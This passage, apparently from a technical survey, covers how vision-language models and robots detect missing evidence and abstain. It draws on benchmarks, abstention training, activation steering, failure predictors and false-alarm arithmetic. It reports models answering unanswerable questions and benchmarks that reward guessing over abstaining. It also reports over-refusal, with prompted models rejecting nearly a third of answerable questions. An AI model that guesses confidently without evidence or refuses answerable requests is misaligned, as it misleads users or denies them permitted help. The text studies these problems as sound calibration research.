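*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than the other studies, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 real videos. It adds a middle category for questions where the video gives clues but not the answer. For example, if a worker is scraping a patch of floor beside finished flooring, a viewer can reasonably say what will "probably" happen next. The models answered once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that let them choose between an answer, a hedged guess and a refusal.

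| | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable questions, plain prompt | 47.9% | 39.4% |
| Same, with three options offered | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Wrongly refused answerable questions, three options | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Made a suitable guess from clues, plain prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Same, with three options offered | 49.8% | 24.3% |
| Refused unanswerable questions with no video, plain prompt | 5.2% | 15.8% |

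Both models still depended heavily on the prompt, but when it offered refusal as an option, they used it with few false alarms. The last row is the most surprising, because Terra refused nearly half of the unanswerable questions when it had the video but only about one in twenty when the video was missing. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that detects when an object is hidden will also detect when an upload has failed.

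Other recent tests with missing images found similar failures. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports that models given ordinary prompts produced unsupported answers in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases where the image was absent, blank or irrelevant. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three open models never refused a question when the image was missing. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

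ClueProbe also shows a weakness in tests with only two categories. TRAPSBench counts "probably the left bin" as a failure to abstain, although the word "probably" tells the user that the answer is uncertain. For a robot choosing which cupboard to search first, a hedged guess may be more useful than a refusal.

### Why models answer anyway

The misleading camera angles produce the clearest failures of perception, because the model hardly represents the fact it would need. Failures with hidden objects are harder to attribute to perception, because models can often report that an object is out of view. In the three models the Meta team probed, the activations also distinguished unanswerable questions even when the replies did not.

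Instructions explain part of the gap between what models register and what they say. Adding one sentence to TRAPSBench's standard prompt, which calls for a final answer, nearly doubled the best score. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that many tests have a model judge whether a question is answerable, which doesn't show whether it would abstain unprompted. A developer who relies on such a test could overestimate how often the model will abstain when a user simply asks a question.

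The habit of answering may also come from training. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, asked ten open models the same question with the right image, a blank one and two wrong ones. Before any further training, the models gave unsupported answers for between 45.0% and 88.2% of the blank and wrong images. The paper argues that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so models are never rewarded for declining, and that training on examples of declining can change this.

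Even with better instructions, models still answer some questions they should decline. GPT-5 Pro answered 36% of TRAPSBench's unanswerable questions under the guided prompt. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, a prompt that made GPT-5 mini check the evidence before answering raised its correct abstention on hidden objects from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Developers should measure both abstention and accuracy with the exact prompt the finished system will use, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or model changes.

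## Training systems to recognise and act on missing evidence

Developers can get a model to abstain more often by prompting it or by changing what its training rewards. Most tests of language models mark an answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I can't tell", so a model that guesses what is behind a wall scores at least as well as one that abstains.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k, and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - k(1-p)$ from answering, so answering pays only when

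$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a ball has rolled into one of two bins behind a wall, a model that picks a bin has a 50% chance of being right:

| Penalty $k$ | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score for picking a bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −4 |

When a benchmark doesn't penalise wrong answers, a model can expect a higher score from guessing than from abstaining, however little evidence it has seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the vast majority of popular benchmarks score answers this way. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains. Developers who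 choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the same model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they aren't. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. SimpleQA tests missing knowledge rather than missing perception, but the confidence threshold for answering is the same for both.

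The threshold helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident but right 60% of the time will answer when $k$ is 9, and lose 3 points per question on average. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state a confidence with each answer, and combines the usual reward for correctness with one based on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence avoids the Brier penalty but earns 0. Ordinary code can then choose $k$ for each task and compare the stated confidence with the threshold.

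### Training a model to decide before it answers

Training examples, like test questions, must not give away whether a question is answerable. TUBench created unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells, and a simple classifier could identify the unanswerable cases over 99% of the time from the images alone.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* built a cleaner set, called VAD-R, from unedited photographs. A language model wrote the questions, and filtering left 30,386. The researchers then removed questions whose wording alone revealed whether they were answerable. A second model checked the 4,066 remaining unanswerable questions against the photographs, and only 926 passed. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the set to 1,852, each with a written explanation. The unanswerable questions also have labels for six kinds of evidence gap.

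Eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when answering directly, but identified 78.0% of them when the prompt asked whether each question was answerable. The same change raised the rate for three closed models from 16.3% to 94.9%. Part of that improvement came from a greater tendency to judge any question unanswerable, since the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the answerable ones.

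The study's training method, Rep2Act, makes the model commit to a decision before it writes anything else:

1. With the model frozen, a small classifier learns to predict from its internal activations whether a question is answerable.
2. The model then learns to write a decision letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, followed by its reasoning and its reply. Training adjusts the classifier and a small set of added weights.
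3. A *margin loss* penalises narrow decisions. If $v_A$ and $v_U$ are the model's scores for the two letters, the loss is $\max(0,\ \gamma - s(v_A - v_U))$, where $s$ is 1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. It reaches zero only when the right letter leads by at least $\gamma$.
4. A second loss keeps the reply consistent with the letter. It requires the correct explanation to be more probable after the right letter than after the wrong one.
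5. In use, the software averages the classifier's probability with the model's own probability for the letters, inserts the likelier letter, and lets the model continue.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The first three rows give the share of questions on which it correctly chose whether to answer or abstain, and the remaining rows give its accuracy on ordinary visual questions.

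| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-R, the same kind of question as in training | 56.67% | 86.33% |
| TUBench | 53.27% | 56.84% |
| UNK-VQA | 50.64% | 55.38% |
| POPE | 86.04% | 85.85% |
| GQA | 60.09% | 59.71% |
| TextVQA | 79.56% | 79.25% |

The model lost very little on ordinary questions, and a seven-billion-parameter version lost at most 0.64 points. But the gain nearly disappeared on the two benchmarks built by other people. The paper describes this as effective generalisation, partly because the small model slightly outscored GPT-4o under TUBench's own rules. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and 55% to 57% is a poor result for a choice between two options.

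The two special losses account for less than half of the improvement on VAD-R. The same training reached 73.00% without them, about 78% with either one alone, and 86.33% with both.

The explanation matters too, because a robot that correctly declines to answer but identifies the wrong object as the cause would move the wrong box. An older method in the same comparison used a classifier to decide when to insert a fixed apology, and the untrained model then gave the reason. This method made the right decision 81.33% of the time, but gave a correct answer or a valid reason only 26.00% of the time.

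### Steering a model without retraining it

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, leave the model's weights alone and change its activations while it reads the question. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The procedure is as follows:

1. They make unanswerable questions in four ways: swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise, or removing the correct option from a list.
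2. They keep the unanswerable questions on which the model already abstains and the answerable ones it gets right.
3. They find the three features most associated with abstaining and the three most associated with answering, and add up each group's directions to get $v_A$ and $v_C$.
4. For a new question $x$, they change the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + g(x)\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C)$$

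The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $g(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the activity of the abstention features, so the method mostly amplifies an existing tendency to abstain.

On UNK-VQA, steering raised LLaVA-1.6's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on $k$, the penalty for an error relative to the credit for a correct answer. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, steering improves the total score when $k$ is above about 0.54, even if every lost correct answer becomes a wrong one. A prompt that encouraged abstention raised the abstention rate to 93.8%, but reduced accuracy on answerable questions to 6.1%.

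The sparse features added little. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies was 38.2 when steering with ordinary activations, compared with 38.7 for Dr. No and 35.2 for the unsteered model. Hasanov and colleagues also tuned the method, using labelled validation questions to choose the layer and steering strength for each benchmark.

### Robots that predict their own errors

Robotics researchers were training failure predictors well before vision-language models existed. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues flew a small drone through a forest, using one forward camera to judge distances. They wanted a second network to predict from the image when those judgments would be bad, so they needed examples of errors to train it.

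The researchers made the training examples by recording the same scenes with a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably. For each image, software checked which candidate flight paths the single-camera system had correctly marked as safe or blocked. The predictor learned from 50,000 images and their recent motion to give a score between 0 and 1. When the score was above 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways or up and down for three seconds to get a better view. With this method, the drone flew more than 1,000 m on average before a pilot had to intervene.

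The predictor raised alarms at overexposed images, sudden turns and open ground, which its training data didn't include. It also outperformed the depth system's own uncertainty estimate. But the researchers had no reference measurements in flight, so they couldn't count the false alarms.

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, extended the idea to let robots keep labelling their own errors after deployment. A robot can find these errors by comparing its cameras with a better sensor, which only a few robots in a fleet need to carry, or by checking whether its estimates agree as it moves. Their predictors learned to predict errors caused by reflections, lens flare and the robot's own shadow without anyone listing these problems. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) had already used such predictions to choose routes. Serious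 navigation failures are too rare to learn from directly, so its method predicted them from the much more common errors in perception.

This way of labelling misses blind spots that both sensors share. If a van blocks both the camera and the better sensor, their readings agree and the software records no error. The predictor can learn that puddles cause camera errors, but it gets no example of a child hidden behind the van.

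*SAFE* (2025) applies the idea to *vision-language-action models*, which turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It trains a small network to detect failures, using a model's internal features from successful and failed runs. Its better version reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on tasks absent from training. A detector that treats anything unfamiliar as a failure fell from 0.80 to 0.71. That rule suits a general-purpose robot poorly because such a robot often does new tasks successfully.

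Because an alarm is most useful before the mistake, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, 2026). VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp, so that the robot can choose a response. They set the alarm threshold on separate runs to limit both false alarms and late or missed detections. If no threshold meets both limits, the method certifies none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test settings, depending on the limits. *ActProbe* (2026) instead monitors how consistent and how large the robot's planned actions are. It did worse than VLA-TuG on every new task where Podolinsky and colleagues tested both.

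### Learning blind spots from people

A robot may also be unable to perceive the feature that distinguishes a safe situation from a dangerous one. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. Its software cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, so the car keeps driving. They call a state a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that the agent perceives as that state.

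The labels come from a person who can tell apart situations that look the same to the agent. The person either corrects the agent's mistakes or demonstrates the task while the agent records where it would have acted differently. Both kinds of label are unreliable. Ten uneventful drives don't prove that a state is safe, because an ambulance may come on the eleventh. When the agent would have acted differently from the demonstrator, both actions may have been good. The software estimates how often each kind of label is wrong, infers the most likely true label for each state, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states that nobody has labelled. The agent asks for help when the classifier predicts a blind spot.

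Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to recognise their blind spots from a simulated expert in two simple games. In one, the agent moved a paddle to catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit, but couldn't tell the two apart. With an expert who objected only to serious mistakes, corrections gave an F1 score (which combines missed blind spots and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.52 on new states. Demonstrations gave 0.27, because a good player stays away from bad fruit and so never shows what happens close to it. Labels from randomly chosen states gave up to 0.83, but collecting them requires putting the system into those states, which a person can't do with a real car.

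In the other game, an agent that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored about 13. After learning from corrections, the agent asked 14% of the time and scored −125. This was a large improvement over never asking, but the agent still made many mistakes that lost it points.

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. A car might learn to ask for help near large white vehicles, because some of them are ambulances. If nothing visible is associated with the danger, more feedback won't help the car recognise it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits. That task was easier because the agent could find the edits by looking.

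### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal moments, and 1% of moments are failures. In 10,000 moments there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 90. It also raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 moments. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. If $\pi$ is the share of moments that are failures, the general formula is

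$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of moments that are failures | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 89% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A detector can therefore look excellent in a laboratory where the robot often fails, but become a nuisance once the robot rarely fails. If this one checks every second, it raises about 178 false alarms an hour. A driver who hears one every 20 seconds will soon stop listening, and if they ignore half the alarms, they respond to only 45% of failures. Tesla faces the same trade-off when it sets its degradation detector. If each alarm instead triggered a three-second manoeuvre like the drone's, the machine would spend nearly nine minutes of every hour responding to false alarms.

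To make half the alarms right without missing more failures, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%. Requiring a second check with the same error rates to agree would raise the share of correct alarms to about 77% if the two checks' errors were independent, but the pair would catch only 81% of failures. The developer could also choose a milder response. If slowing down does 1 unit of harm and an unprevented failure does 100, slowing down when an alarm has a 15% chance of being right prevents 15 units of harm on average, provided that slowing down prevents the failure. An emergency stop in traffic might do more harm than it prevents.

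Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to tell operators what an alarm means. They calculate that at least 58% to 71% of VLA-TuG's alarms are right, depending on the threshold. An operator whose robot fails less often than theirs would have to recalculate these percentages.

Tests of abstention can mislead in the same way, because half of VAD-R's questions are unanswerable. If only 5% of a user's questions were unanswerable, and Rep2Act's model erred on 14% of both the answerable and the unanswerable ones, about three-quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. The real share would probably be lower, because the model's losses on ordinary questions are small and VAD-R deliberately uses answerable and unanswerable questions that are hard to tell apart.

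### How far the learned signals transfer

The case for a general signal of failure is strongest in robots. *SAFE* reports that when a model is failing, its internal features move into the same "failure zone" whatever the task. The plot of that zone covers only one model on ten tasks, but the scores on withheld tasks support it. In language models, Hasanov and colleagues used one set of impossible maths problems to find features that raised abstention on other impossible problems from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by only about two points.

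The detectors fail under larger changes. VLA-TuG shows this most clearly because its tests withhold progressively more. The score below measures how many failures the detector catches in time at false-alarm rates of up to 40%. Perfect detection would score 100, and random alarms at most about 20.

| What is new in the test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| The combination of familiar skills and objects | 67.0 | 47.0 |
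| The whole skill, such as stacking | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| A task on a real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 |

The certified limits were also less reliable on new tasks. The limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of certified settings, whereas all the limits held every time on familiar tasks. Rabiee and Biswas likewise warn that their predictors can err on data unlike the training data.

Steering also works better for some kinds of missing evidence than for others. Dr. No improved abstention most when the image, question and options didn't fit together, and least when the correct option was missing from the list, even though its examples included such lists. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the unsteered model had the better balance. The probes in TRAPSBench transferred well between some kinds of missing evidence and hardly at all between others. Developers can reasonably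 expect a trained detector to handle variations on the kinds of missing evidence it was trained on, but they have little reason to trust it with a new kind.

### Testing on withheld gaps

To find out which kinds of gap a detector can recognise without examples, a developer should remove one whole kind from the training data, such as every case of glare, test the trained detector on it, and repeat this for each kind. A random split of the data can't show this, because every kind of gap then appears in both training and testing. The developer must also not use the withheld cases to choose the alarm threshold or the steering strength.

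Like a test of abstention, this test needs matched normal cases, and the developer has to adjust the results for how common failures are in real use. It also needs enough failures, because a detector that catches all 30 failures of a withheld kind in the test could still miss nearly one in ten failures of that kind in general. The test should also record whether the robot slowed down or looked again, since a correct alarm is useless if the planner doesn't act on it.

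### Where a fixed map is better

Coverage maps and tool contracts need none of this training. Ray casting marks the space behind a van as unknown even if the software has never processed a van before, so it can't label a scene clear just because the scene is unfamiliar. Similarly, an agent with an idempotency key can safely resend a payment without judging whether the first request arrived.

Fixed maps and contracts cover only what somebody can specify in advance. A drawing of a car's sensors doesn't show that a puddle will look like a hole or that the sun will wash out the image this afternoon, but a learned detector can catch some of those cases. The developer can combine the two by letting the detector only add caution. It may mark a visible patch of road as unreliable, but it must never mark a cell as clear when the map has left it unknown. A missed detection then leaves the car no worse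 off than with the map alone, and the detector's drawback is its false alarms.

A coverage map stays valid until somebody moves a sensor or changes the shape of the machine, but Rabiee and Biswas point out that a failure predictor needs retraining whenever the perception software changes. A developer who updates that software monthly therefore also has to repeat the withheld-gap tests monthly.
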